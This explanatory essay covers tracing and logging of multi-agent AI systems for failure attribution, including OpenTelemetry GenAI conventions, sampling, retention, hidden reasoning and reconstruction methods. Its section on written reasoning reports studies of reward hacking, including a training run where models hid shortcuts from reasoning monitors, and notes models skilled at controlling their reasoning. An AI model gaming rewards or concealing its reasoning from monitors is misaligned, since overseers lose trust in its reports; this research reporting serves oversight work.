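| Where does the system log? | Whole runs; single calls to models and tools; messages between agents or components |
| What does it log? | Agents' identities and states; inputs and results; times and costs; stated reasoning; permissions |
| How does it log? | Code inside the agent's software; interception at an outside boundary |

The systems commonly record individual calls to models and tools, but they record the links between agents less consistently. Wang and colleagues point out that recording both ends of an interaction is not enough. If the retailer's log shows an instruction going out and the payment firm's log shows one coming in, an investigator still needs something that identifies them as the same instruction.

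Fewer systems record an agent's reasoning and permissions than its inputs, outputs and timings. According to Wang and colleagues, this is because a tool call is an observable event, whereas someone has to set up the system to write out the agent's reasons or store its permissions with each action. If the payment firm's log leaves out permissions, it can show that the agent moved 420 euros but not under whose authority.

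Most of the systems in the survey rely on code inside the agent's software, and only a few combine it with interception from outside. Combining them helps because inside code has the context but misses whatever nobody instrumented, while outside interception catches more but produces records that need matching up afterwards. The survey describes what researchers have built and doesn't measure how companies log their own agents.

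### What the products store by default

Companies mostly use ready-made tools to record agent runs. LangSmith is a commercial tracing service from LangChain, which also makes a popular agent framework. By default, LangSmith logs every trace that an instrumented application produces, according to LangChain. Langfuse and Arize Phoenix are similar open-source tools. Opik is also open source, and it organizes its records into traces, spans and threads, according to Comet's *Tracing Core Concepts*.

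*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) used Langfuse to record fully instrumented traces of agents' activity, model calls, tool calls, memory operations, delegation between agents and safety-check decisions. A typical run produced tens to a few hundred spans, and a representative run of a database assistant produced 64.

Earlier versions of Langfuse exported nearly every span, and Langfuse says that spans from web requests, databases and queues made the traces noisy. Since version 4 of its Python software and version 5 of its JavaScript software, a default filter keeps only spans related to language models and drops those from web requests, databases and frameworks|Langfuse.

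If the retailer had relied on spans from its database library instead of wrapping the lookup tool, the trace would be missing the memory read at step 3. Operators can turn the filter off, and it always keeps spans that developers create with Langfuse's own software. A custom filter can also leave spans without a parent in the trace if it removes the span they link back to.

### How evidence disappears

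#### Sampling

LangSmith and Langfuse both keep every trace unless the operator chooses to keep only a random share, usually to save money. Langfuse's *Sampling* explains that its Python software decides at a trace's first span whether to keep it, and sends nothing from traces it doesn't select. The software therefore decides before anyone can know whether the run will fail.

Suppose the retailer processes 30,000 refunds a month, pays the wrong customer once in every 10,000 refunds and keeps 20% of its traces. It can expect three wrong payments a month. When a customer complains about one of them, there is a 20% chance that the retailer kept the trace of that run. The chance that at least one of the three runs has a saved trace is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. To have a 95% chance of at least one trace to study, the retailer would have to wait for 14 wrong payments, or nearly five months.

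Sampling by several services makes this worse. If the payment firm also keeps 20% of its traces, chosen independently, the two firms keep both halves of only 4% of runs. OpenSearch's *Sampling Strategies* recommends that each service follow the decision made at the start of the trace. That would bring the figure back to 20%, but the payment firm would have to accept the retailer's decision.

Tail sampling instead selects traces after their spans arrive, so the operator can keep every trace that contains an error. This works well for crashes, but in the refund run every operation has a success status. If the checker runs after sampling, nothing in the trace distinguishes it from a successful run when the sampler selects traces. The retailer would do better to record every run that moves money and sample the rest, which LangSmith's rules for tracing particular requests allow.

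#### Truncation and limits

Long texts can be cut off before they are stored. Trigger.dev's *Increased OTel attribute limits* reports that its platform for background tasks had been cutting off large AI messages before they reached Langfuse. Its listed settings now allow 131,072 bytes per value, or very roughly 33,000 tokens of English text. An agent's prompt can be much longer than that, and if the end is cut off, the newest messages are lost, including the latest tool result. Langfuse itself now keeps very large inputs and outputs intact, according to *Keep large observation content inspectable* (Pakzad, 2026), but it can't restore text that another program has already cut off.

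Services also limit the size of a trace. LangSmith rejects anything beyond 25,000 spans, and Sumo Logic, a log-management company, drops spans beyond 10,000 on its current connections. Few runs reach these limits. Sumo Logic's time limit could matter more, because all the spans in a trace must fall within 24 hours. If the retailer's checker ran two days after the transfer, its finding could not be added to the trace of the run it checked.

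#### Storage volume

Full traces take up a lot of space, averaging 4.6 MB per agent request in the XPerf measurements, with a maximum of 27.46 MB. At the average size, traces of the retailer's 30,000 refunds would take up 138 GB a month, though a simple refund would probably produce a smaller trace.

Much of this volume can be repetition, because each prompt contains the conversation so far. A trace that stores every prompt in full therefore stores the early messages repeatedly. If each of 100 calls adds 1,000 tokens, the prompts total 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. Storing each message once, with a list of the messages in each prompt, would cut the volume about fiftyfold without losing evidence. This seems a much better way to save money than sampling.

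#### Retention

Even a complete trace may be gone by the time somebody needs it. The default periods differ enormously:

| Product | How long trace contents stay available |
|---|---|
| LangSmith, base tier | 14 days |
| LangSmith, extended tier | Up to 180 days for new cloud traces since 14 September 2026 |
| Langfuse, cloud service | 30 days, 90 days or 3 years, depending on the plan |
| Langfuse, on the customer's own servers | No limit |
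| Arize Phoenix | No limit |

The 14-day figure comes from LangChain's *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?*, which says that deleted traces cannot be recovered. Langfuse's *Data Retention* gives the same warning about deleted data. Phoenix keeps data indefinitely by default, according to Arize. LangChain gives cost and privacy law as reasons for shorter retention periods.

A customer who notices a missing refund on a monthly bank statement could easily complain after day 14. By then LangSmith would have deleted the run's inputs and outputs, although LangChain may keep some metadata indefinitely and the monitoring graphs would still work. The retailer would have only something like Zhu and Pu's metadata view, which was enough to detect failures but not to find their origins.

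Lengthening the retention period after the complaint wouldn't help, because LangChain applies such changes only to new traces. The retailer could save an individual trace by moving it to the extended tier, or copy its inputs and outputs into a dataset, which LangSmith keeps indefinitely. New automatic evaluators in LangSmith move the traces they score to the extended tier by default, so a checker set up this way would preserve the evidence automatically if it ran within the first 14 days.

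## Traces and the OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI

OpenTelemetry, the open standard that many tracing products accept, builds a trace from a few fields on each span. Its conventions for generative AI add fields for model calls, agents and tools, but leave out the text of messages and tool results by default.

### How spans form a trace

When the refund request arrives, tracing code in the retailer's harness opens the first span, called the root. The code generates a random trace identifier for the run and a random span identifier for this operation, and records the start time. For each later operation, the code opens a new span with the same trace identifier, a new span identifier, and a parent identifier, which is the span identifier of the operation that started the new one.

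When an operation ends, the code adds the end time to the span. It sets the span's status to "error" if the operation failed and normally leaves it unset otherwise. A span can also hold attributes, which are named values such as a model's name or the number of tokens it used.

The harness exports each span after it ends, so it exports the lookup agent's spans before the root span. The storage service then gathers all the spans with the same trace identifier and uses the parent identifiers to rebuild the tree.

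The retailer's nine spans for the refund run might look like this. They share a trace identifier, and none has an error status. Their names follow OpenTelemetry's conventions, in which "chat" means a call to a model.

| Span | Parent | Name | Start–end (seconds) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | none | invoke_agent orchestrator | 0.0–9.6 | The whole refund, as the retailer sees it |
| a2 | a1 | chat | 0.1–1.3 | The orchestrator's model reads the request and asks for a lookup |
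| a3 | a1 | invoke_agent lookup | 1.3–4.1 | The lookup agent runs |
| a4 | a3 | chat | 1.4–2.3 | The lookup agent's model calls the lookup tool |
| a5 | a3 | execute_tool find_reference | 2.3–2.4 | The tool reads memory and returns the stale reference |
| a6 | a3 | chat | 2.4–4.0 | The lookup agent's model passes on the reference |
| a7 | a1 | chat | 4.1–5.4 | The orchestrator's model writes the payment instruction |
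| a8 | a1 | invoke_agent payment | 5.4–8.3 | The harness sends the instruction and gets "success" back |
| a9 | a1 | chat | 8.3–9.5 | The orchestrator's model writes a closing reply |

The transfer is missing from the trace because it happened on the payment firm's systems, and the two firms' traces connect only if the firms pass identifiers to each other. The checker is missing too, because it ran after the root span had closed.

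### Why parent links don't show where data came from

An investigator who starts at the payment span (a8) and follows the parent links reaches the orchestrator's root span (a1), where the path ends. To trace the reference back to the lookup agent, where the fault began, the investigator would have to move to a different branch of the tree, and no parent link leads there from the payment.

A span also has only one parent, but the payment instruction drew on at least two sources. The amount came from the customer's request and the reference from the lookup agent's reply. OpenTelemetry lets developers add further links between spans, but their code can record only the dependencies it can identify. When a model's prompt contains two references and the model copies one of them, the harness receives only the result.

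The times rule out some explanations without confirming any. The lookup finished before the orchestrator wrote the payment instruction, so the instruction could have used the lookup's result.

Searching the stored messages for the stale reference works well if the reference appears in only one place. But if the orchestrator's prompt also contained an old order with the same reference, the search would find both, and the text wouldn't show which one the model copied. So even a trace with complete text can't replace an explicit record of where each value came from.

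### What the conventions record

Semantic conventions are agreed names and meanings for attributes. OpenTelemetry already had them for web requests and databases, but Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) points out that these are no use for describing a model call. The conventions for generative AI define a set of operations and list the attributes for each. The table combines OpenTelemetry's rules for model calls and tools with those in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. Some fields in the middle column apply only when the information is available.

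| Operation | Fields recorded without opting in | Fields recorded only if the operator opts in |
|---|---|---|
| Model call (`chat` and similar) | Provider, requested model, model that answered, token counts, reason the model stopped | Input messages, output messages, system instructions, tool definitions |
| `create_agent` | Agent's name, identifier, description and version | System instructions |
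| `invoke_agent` | The agent fields above, conversation identifier, token counts | Input messages, output messages, system instructions, tool definitions |
| `execute_tool` | Tool's name, type and description, call identifier | Arguments, result |
| `retrieval` | Identifier of the data source, number of results requested | Query text, retrieved documents |

The conventions also define an `invoke_workflow` operation for processes that follow a fixed sequence of steps instead of letting an agent choose them. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the newest version adds operations for planning and memory, and that none of these spans appear unless the framework or its tracing code produces them.

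Some default fields help with attribution even without any text. An agent's version number can show which code and prompts were running, which the retailer's engineers would need to know to rule out run B. The name of the model that answered can differ from the one requested. In Greptime's example, a dated version of GPT-4o answers a request for GPT-4o, and anyone re-running the step would want that version.

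Each span also has a kind. OpenTelemetry recommends "client" for an agent on a remote service and "internal" for one running in the same process. The payment span (a8) would be a client span, so it covers sending the instruction and receiving the answer, but not what the payment firm's agent did in between.

The conventions also include an event for evaluation results, which holds a score, a label and a free-text explanation. The retailer could use it to record the checker's finding.

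### Content capture is off by default

OpenTelemetry states that tracing code should not capture instructions, user messages or model outputs by default, but should let users opt in. Its main reasons are that the text is often sensitive and often large. Storing it can be expensive, regulations may restrict it, and a company may want fewer people to see customers' messages than to see response times. The conventions include similar privacy warnings for tool arguments and results, and advise against recording tool definitions by default because of their size.

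OpenTelemetry's older *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* had a looser rule, which allowed tracing code to capture prompts and replies as long as users could turn this off.

With only the default fields, the refund trace would contain the table's first four columns plus model names and token counts, but no payment reference. Runs A and B would look almost the same. If run B's prompt was longer because it contained the old order, only someone who knew the usual length could suspect this from the higher token count. Zhu and Pu's OpenTelemetry view had the same gap.

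The same default applies in products. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* uses the coding assistant VS Code Copilot as its example. One setting turns on tracing, and a separate one adds prompts, replies, tool arguments and tool results. If a team changes only the first setting, the trace shows every model call and tool call, so it looks complete in a viewer even though it lacks that content.

Operators who want the text can put it directly on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable mainly for testing environments or where the volume is manageable and the storage complies with privacy rules. For production systems with sensitive data or a lot of traffic, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference to it on the span. Operators can then restrict access to the text more tightly than access to the rest of the trace.

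Storing the text separately could also let the retailer keep the text of every refund while keeping only 20% of its traces, because under OpenTelemetry's rules, tracing code should pass the text to the operator's upload function whether or not sampling keeps the trace. But Greptime notes that the text can also have its own retention period, so a span may outlast the text it refers to. The recommended method was also unfinished when OpenTelemetry published these rules, which contain a to-do note in place of a common format for the references.

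Opting in doesn't guarantee complete text either, because the conventions let tracing code filter or shorten messages. For retrieved documents, the only properties they recommend are an identifier and a relevance score. If the retailer recorded the memory read as a retrieval, its trace might identify the memory entry without storing what the entry contained that day. If somebody had since corrected the entry, an investigator who opened it would find the right reference and might wrongly clear the lookup agent.

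### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect models to tools. The harness acts as a client and sends requests to an MCP server, which runs the tool. If the retailer moved its lookup tool to its own MCP server, the harness and the server would each record the call, but in separate traces, because they run as separate programs.

OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions link the client's and server's spans for a tool call. When the client calls the tool, it opens a span and puts that span's identifiers in the request's `_meta` field. The server reads them and opens its own span with the client's span as the parent. According to Greptime, both spans can record the MCP method, the session and the tool's name. If other tracing code has already opened a span for the tool call, the MCP code should add its details to that span instead of creating a duplicate.

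If the server also traced its database query, the query's span would appear under the server's span in the same tree and record what the wrapper around the lookup function missed.

The client and server must use the same names for the fields that carry the identifiers, or the server won't find them and the trace will break. A finalized document from the Model Context Protocol project sets these names. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, had to modify private code in version 1 of the official MCP package to read the identifiers on the server side, and this worked only for servers in the same process. Version 2 of the package passes the identifiers on without these changes.

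### A changing standard

OpenTelemetry formed a working group on generative AI in April 2024. Its early conventions covered little beyond model calls, and most of the conventions for agents came later. The first five rows of the table below come from Greptime and the last comes from Wang.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | Stores a conversation in three attributes instead of one event per message; renames `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name` |
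| 1.38 | Adds evaluation results, tool definitions and details of tool calls |
| 1.39 | Adds the MCP conventions |
| 1.40 | Adds retrieval spans and counts of cached tokens |
| 1.41 | Adds workflows and counts of reasoning tokens; separates remote from local agent calls |
| 1.42 (June 2026) | Moves the generative AI and MCP conventions to their own repository |

Moving the generative AI conventions to a new repository lets them change on their own schedule. By late November 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* marked all the current attributes as moved. The conventions in the new repository still had "Development" status, meaning that names and structures could change. Wang reports that the repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026.

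Old and new formats also coexist. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* tells the makers of existing tracing code to keep producing version 1.36 or earlier by default and to offer the latest version as an option. This avoids breaking existing dashboards, but two teams at the retailer could install the same tracing package and still store the same conversation in different places.

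Suppose the retailer switched to the new format in March and an investigator later searches the whole year's traces for the stale reference. A search of the new input-messages attribute would find nothing from before March, even if the older traces contain the reference in separate message events. The investigator could easily conclude that the problem began then. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) warns that mismatched names make dashboards show zeros without producing an error.

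Even specialists can get field names wrong. Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, gives `gen_ai.usage.total_tokens` as an example of a correct field in version 1.37 of the conventions, but OpenTelemetry's list has fields for input and output tokens and none for the total.

### OpenInference and other vocabularies

OpenInference, the related set of conventions that Zhu and Pu tested, is one of several that developers created before OpenTelemetry offered much for generative AI. It also uses OpenTelemetry spans, so identifiers, parents and times work the same way. The attributes differ, with OpenInference's names beginning with `llm` and OpenTelemetry's with `gen_ai`.

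Groves puts OpenInference and Langfuse in the lowest tier of what Groves calls a personal ranking of tracing tools. Both have adapters that replace OpenTelemetry's attribute names with their own, so only a storage service that supports those names can interpret the data. Groves works for Datadog, which is not neutral because it was among the first commercial platforms to support the newer OpenTelemetry names.

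Groves mostly judges how easily a company can switch between tools. For failure attribution, a renamed field is as good as the original if its value is preserved and someone knows what the new name means. Changing the trace's structure can do more damage. OpenLIT, which Groves ranks near the top, attaches tool calls to the parent span as attributes instead of giving each call its own span. In the refund run, the memory read would then have no start time, end time or status of its own. OpenInference's unfamiliar names would probably hinder an investigator less than a missing span.

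### When the same name means different things

Even when two systems use the same field name, they may not mean the same thing by it. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* gives several examples:

- The workflow name can be the name of the first chain in LangChain, or of a crew (a team of agents) in another framework, CrewAI.
- An evaluation score of 1 can mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another.
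- The provider field can be wrong about who ran the model, because many companies offer models through an interface that copies OpenAI's.

The last of these could mislead an investigator who suspects a particular provider's model. OpenTelemetry suggests also checking the model's name and the server's address.

Token counts have a similar problem because providers report cached tokens in different ways. OpenTelemetry's conventions count these tokens as input, and version 1.40 added special instructions for Anthropic's models. Tracing code that doesn't follow those instructions could make a long prompt look short.

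### Is a common vocabulary necessary?

The usual reply to these complaints is that an imperfect common vocabulary is better than none, because investigators can't join records from different tools without one. For example, the evaluation tool TruLens stores the arguments of an MCP tool call under `ai.observability.mcp.input_arguments`, while OpenTelemetry uses `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`. A program that searches for one name will miss the other. Translating each of five vocabularies directly into all the others takes 20 converters, but only five are needed to translate them into a shared vocabulary.

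Trace and parent identifiers are enough to join spans from different tools into one tree, even if the tools name their attributes differently. For a single failure with nine spans, an engineer could also match the names by hand in a few minutes. A standard vocabulary becomes necessary when software has to compare thousands of runs, for instance to find every refund in which an agent used an outdated memory entry.

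The retailer can reduce the problems caused by changing names by storing the version of the conventions with each trace. Groves also recommends checking the spans that a system produces, which OpenTelemetry's Weaver tool can do automatically by comparing attributes with the official list. Such checks are particularly important for tracing code that a company writes with a language model's help. Groves warns that models tend to reproduce the most common conventions, which in May 2026 still predated version 1.37.

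## What is lost without prompts, memory and reasoning

With content capture off, a trace of the refund run shows that the lookup agent called its model, read memory and replied. It leaves out the agent's internal state, which here means everything that shaped the reply but isn't part of it. Without that state, an investigator may know that the lookup agent went wrong at step 3 but not what to repair.

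### Kinds of internal state

Suppose memory held two references for the customer on the day of the refund, the stale one and a newer one. The lookup agent could have returned the stale reference for several reasons. Its tool might have returned only the stale one. The tool might have returned both, and the harness might have cut off the newer one before the model received it. Or the model might have received both and picked the wrong one. The agent's reply would be the same in all three cases, but the retailer would need to fix the tool in the first, the harness in the second and the agent's instructions in the third.

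| Internal state | What it would reveal about step 3 |
|---|---|
| Full input to each model call | Whether the model received one reference or two, and with what dates |
| System configuration (instructions, tools, code) | Whether anyone had told the agent to prefer the newest entry |
| Memory contents and versions | Whether a newer reference existed at that moment |
| Model version and sampling settings | Which model made the choice, and how much chance was involved |
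| Written reasoning | The reason the model gave for its choice, if it wrote one |
| Activations | Which parts of the input affected the choice, if anyone could interpret them |

Memory needs its own record because a tool result contains only the entries retrieved from memory, not the others stored there. If the retailer logs every write to memory with its time, it can rebuild the contents at step 3 by replaying the earlier writes.

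Sampling settings matter because a model usually draws each token at random from a range of possibilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely tokens. At a high temperature, the model could have been almost equally likely to choose either reference, and the same prompt might produce the right refund on another run.

Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes text. Ordinary logs don't include them, and they are rarely practical to store. A model with 80 layers that each produce 8,192 two-byte numbers per token generates about 1.3 MB of activations per token, or 13 GB for a 10,000-token prompt. A company that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can recompute the activations from the exact input and the same model version. The retailer can't do this with a hosted model, because only the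 provider has the parameters.

### TraceElephant

Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, to measure how much attribution suffers when a log contains only what agents wrote and not what they were responding to. They collected 380 runs of three systems, of which 220 failed:

- Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, failed 85 times.
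- Magentic-One, which has an orchestrator and a fixed set of specialist agents, failed 91 times.
- SWE-Agent, a single coding agent whose planning and tool-use parts count as separate components, failed 44 times.

The first two worked on research questions and web tasks, and SWE-Agent repaired software. A proxy between each system and its model copied every request and reply, including the sampling settings, without any change to the agents.

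Three people with at least a year's experience of debugging such systems labelled the failures. They divided up the runs, marked the responsible component and decisive step in each, and flagged the cases they were unsure about. They then discussed those cases until all three agreed and checked samples of one another's work. Before the discussions, their agreement was 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step (Krippendorff's alpha). The paper doesn't report how many runs had more than one labeller in that first round, so the two figures are hard to judge.

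The best method that worked from the records alone was a GPT-4o agent that could list every step's output and open any single step in full. It also received the correct answer to the task or, for SWE-Agent, the test results. Chen and colleagues then withheld the inputs, the metadata (the task, the agents' instructions and tools, and the system's code), or both.

| What the method could read | Correct agent | Correct step |
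|---|---|---|
| Complete trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither, leaving only outputs | 54% | 17% |

According to the paper's abstract, full traces improve accuracy "by up to 76%". This is a relative gain. Accuracy rises from 17% to 30%, or 13 percentage points, so the method finds the right step in 13 more of every 100 failures and still gets 70 wrong. The paper also describes the 76% as a drop in accuracy, but the drop from 30% to 17% is about 43%.

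The paper's conclusion that complete records matter more for finding the step than for finding the agent is also based on relative figures. The agent score rises by only 22% in relative terms, but that is 12 percentage points, almost the same as the gain for the step.

Removing the inputs lowers step accuracy by 11 points and removing the metadata lowers it by 7, but removing both lowers it by only 13. The inputs and metadata probably overlap, because an agent's instructions appear in its configuration and again at the start of its prompts.

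GPT-4o's age probably doesn't explain the low scores, since the newer models that Zhu and Pu tested on the same benchmark were no better at finding the step. The method was much better at finding late mistakes than early ones. In Magentic-One's failures, it found the decisive step 8% of the time when that step came in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Early mistakes, such as a bad plan, often have no visible effect until much later, as with the stale reference.

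Chen and colleagues also examined the 184 failures in Who&When, whose logs contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. They concluded that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures (about 39) from those logs. The paper gives no details of how they judged each case. In one example, re-running the original system to recover the missing inputs mostly resolved the ambiguity about which step had caused the failure.

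Some of the Who&When logs already contain snippets of the agents' reasoning but, according to Chen and colleagues, they don't record the information each agent had when it made a decision. Without this record, an investigator can't tell an agent that ignored a warning from one that never received it.

### What a re-run needs from the record

TraceElephant includes runnable copies of the three systems, so Chen and colleagues could test whether re-running them helps. Their method selected up to three suspect steps. For each one, it replayed the run to that step, changed the input to steer the model away from the suspected mistake, and examined the next three steps.

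Accuracy on the step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or two more correctly attributed failures in each system (six out of 220). Accuracy on the agent rose from 65.9% to 66.7%. The design may explain part of this modest result. Each replay stopped after three steps, so the method never tested whether the corrected run would have succeeded, which is the criterion in Zhang and colleagues' definition. The model that proposed each suspect step also had to guess what a correct step would have looked like.

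To re-run a step under its original conditions, an investigator needs a record that holds:

- the exact input, including the instructions, tool definitions and any shortened history, as the harness sent it
- the version of the harness's code and the agent's configuration
- the exact model version, the temperature and the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers
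- any blocks of reasoning that the provider returned, unaltered and in order
- the contents of memory, and of any files or databases the agent could read, just before the step
- the results of earlier tool calls, so that the replay can supply them without calling the tools again
- the state of any random number generator, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp's snapshots had left out

Even a model's settings are easy to record wrongly. According to OpenAI's documentation, developers can change the reasoning effort partway through a conversation on its newer models, but the effort field in each response still shows the original setting. A log that copied this field would contain the wrong value after the change.

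The request that the harness sends can also differ from what the model receives. OpenAI's service removes earlier reasoning from the model's context in several situations, such as when the customer switches to another model family. The response's `input_transformations` field helps developers find out why reasoning has disappeared, so a log should keep the response's fields as well as the request.

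#### Changing the history

Removing reasoning also complicates experiments. Suppose the retailer wants to know whether the orchestrator would have caught the error at step 5 if its instructions had told it to check the reference. From GPT-6.2 onward, OpenAI removes any reasoning that follows a change to the history. The instructions come at the start of the prompt, so changing them would remove all of the orchestrator's earlier reasoning.

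Anthropic has a similar rule. According to its *Preserved thinking*, customers using Claude Fable 5.2 can no longer edit the messages, tools or instructions around a block of reasoning during a conversation, though Anthropic still supports legitimate reasons for editing, with some adjustments. Both companies adopted their rules to prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

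If the orchestrator now checks the reference, the retailer can't be sure whether the new instruction or the missing reasoning caused the change. To find out, the retailer would have to re-run step 5 several times with the original instructions but without the earlier reasoning. If the orchestrator still sends the wrong payment as often as before, the missing reasoning probably didn't cause the change.

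This problem doesn't arise on OpenAI's models if the investigator edits one message and has the model regenerate everything after it, because all the remaining reasoning comes before the edit. The retailer could replace the lookup agent's reply at step 4 this way and see what the orchestrator does next.

An investigator who repeats a run with a different model can also lose the earlier reasoning. Claude Fable 5.1 can read reasoning from older Claude models, but according to Anthropic's *migration guide*, the older models can't read its reasoning. A retailer that had moved back from Fable 5.1 to an older model since the failure would therefore have to restore Fable 5.1 to repeat the run properly.

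### Reasoning that the customer cannot read

Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply or call a tool. OpenAI says this reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. If the retailer uses a hosted model, it may be unable to log the reasoning, because the provider doesn't return it.

| Model | Returned by default | Returned on request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted reasoning models | The number of reasoning tokens, plus an encrypted block if OpenAI isn't storing the conversation | A summary |
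| Claude 5 and later | A block of reasoning with the text omitted | A summary |
| gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model | Full text | – |

The Claude row comes from Anthropic's documentation, and the gpt-oss row from a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*. When the harness sends back an encrypted block, the model can continue its earlier reasoning, but only the provider can read the block.

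A company may not notice that its logs lack the model's reasoning until someone needs to read it. In *the text in claude codes extended thinking*, McCanna describes looking for the reasoning in Claude Code's session logs and finding a 600-character signature with no text. McCanna reports that the signature contains the encrypted reasoning, that Anthropic holds the key, and that only customers with an enterprise agreement can get the full text. McCanna warns readers to understand this before promising anyone an audit trail.

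The same default can hide an agent's progress notes. Claude Fable 5.1 writes short notes between tool calls about what it has just found and what it will do next. According to Anthropic's *Prompting per Claude Fable 5.1*, these notes arrive in the same kind of block, which is empty unless the developer changes a display setting. In the refund run, a note might have recorded that the lookup agent had found two references.

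Requesting a reasoning summary doesn't guarantee getting one. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a participant confirmed that concise summaries came back empty on three models, including GPT-5.4. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a respondent described missing summaries as expected behaviour for the older o3 model, particularly when a request included tools, as agents' requests nearly always do.

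Sometimes there is no reasoning to return. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude Opus 5.5 may skip reasoning for simple queries at medium effort, its default. Choosing between two references might well count as a simple query.

An empty reasoning field can therefore mean that the model wrote no reasoning, that the retailer never asked for the text or that the provider failed to return it. If the reasoning token count is above zero, the model did reason and the text is missing. The retailer should probably also store any encrypted reasoning blocks, since it needs them for a re-run and the provider might be able to decrypt them in a serious investigation.

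### Whether written reasoning explains a decision

The argument for treating a model's reasoning as an explanation is that the reasoning helps produce the answer, unlike an explanation requested afterwards. The model writes its reasoning first, and each new token depends on the text so far. If the lookup agent wrote in its reasoning that it chose the older reference because the newer one looked like a typing error, the retailer has a plausible cause and a likely repair.

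There is good evidence that reading a model's reasoning helps people find misbehaviour. *CoT Monitoring* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, tested whether one model could catch another reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. GPT-4o read the reasoning of stronger models as they worked on programming tasks. Monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

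But the argument shows only that the reasoning affects the answer, not that the reasoning mentions everything else that affected the answer. *Watson* (Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which researchers added subtle cues to a prompt. The models changed their answers in response to the cues but didn't mention the cues when asked to justify those answers.

#### Google's training run

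Training can make such omissions more common. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. The reasoning omitted 11.2% of the model's shortcuts at the start of training and 36.4% by the end.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who tracked hacking by reading the reasoning would have concluded that it was going away. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

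An investigator can use these figures to estimate how likely it is that an agent took a shortcut its reasoning doesn't mention. Suppose the investigator thought there was a 50% chance of a shortcut before reading the reasoning, and that agents never mention shortcuts they didn't take. If agents hide 11.2% of their shortcuts, the probability falls to 0.112 / (1 + 0.112), or about 10%. If they hide 36.4%, it falls only to about 27%.

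Google's run was small and contributed to no production model, so the percentages don't apply directly to the agents that companies use. They also concern shortcuts that a model had been penalized for discussing, and the lookup agent had no comparable reason to leave out the stale reference. Its reasoning is more likely to be uninformative because the agent didn't detect its mistake. If it treated the reference as current, its reasoning would probably record only that it had found the customer's reference.

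#### Newer models

Newer models' reasoning may be less reliable as evidence. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what its reasoning contains, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is also strong at this, and that nobody knew when Google released it because the test for this ability did not yet exist.

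Some models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps. If so, even the full text would leave out part of the process that led to an answer.

In failure attribution, a detail's presence in the reasoning is much better evidence than its absence. If the lookup agent's reasoning mentions the newer reference, the model almost certainly received it. If the reasoning doesn't mention it, the model may still have received it, so the retailer should check the full input. An omission from a summary of the reasoning is even weaker evidence, because the summary may have left out a detail that was in the original text.

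A company with a limited budget should therefore prioritize storing inputs over reasoning. It can always log the prompts its own harness sends, whatever the provider returns.

### Reconstructing reasoning afterwards

Where no readable reasoning exists, an investigator can try to infer it. Watson, the system that Rombaut and colleagues built, does this for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. It works in four stages:

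1. A second copy of the model, with the same settings, receives the agent's original prompt and output and writes reasoning that could connect them. If the model can't fill in text between a fixed beginning and end, the copy instead answers the prompt afresh with reasoning, and Watson discards any attempt that reaches a different answer.
2. Watson hides one part of the original prompt at a time and measures how much the probabilities of the output change. A large change means that the hidden part mattered.
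3. Another language model rejects any reasoning that neglects the influential parts of the prompt or dwells on the unimportant ones.
4. After Watson has collected enough accepted versions, a further model merges them into one explanation.

Rombaut and colleagues used Watson to reconstruct the reasoning behind two failures of AutoCodeRover, a coding agent that had looked for a bug in the wrong file. In one case, the reconstruction showed the agent concentrating on a test file. A developer added a hint that the fix was not in any test file, and the agent then found the right place. This is fairly weak evidence that Watson is useful, because the agent's wrong answer already named the test file and the developer could have written the same hint without it.

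A larger experiment addressed this problem by comparing hints based on the answer alone with hints that also used Watson's reasoning. The model answered three sets of 374 multiple-choice questions, then tried again with a hint. Averaged over the three sets, Watson's reasoning raised accuracy on the first attempt after the hint from 59.8% to 61.0% with one way of generating the reasoning, and from 64.3% to 65.0% with the other. With both methods, accuracy on the first set was lower when the hints used Watson's reasoning. The experiment also tests whether the reconstruction helps improve answers, not whether it matches what happened in the original run.

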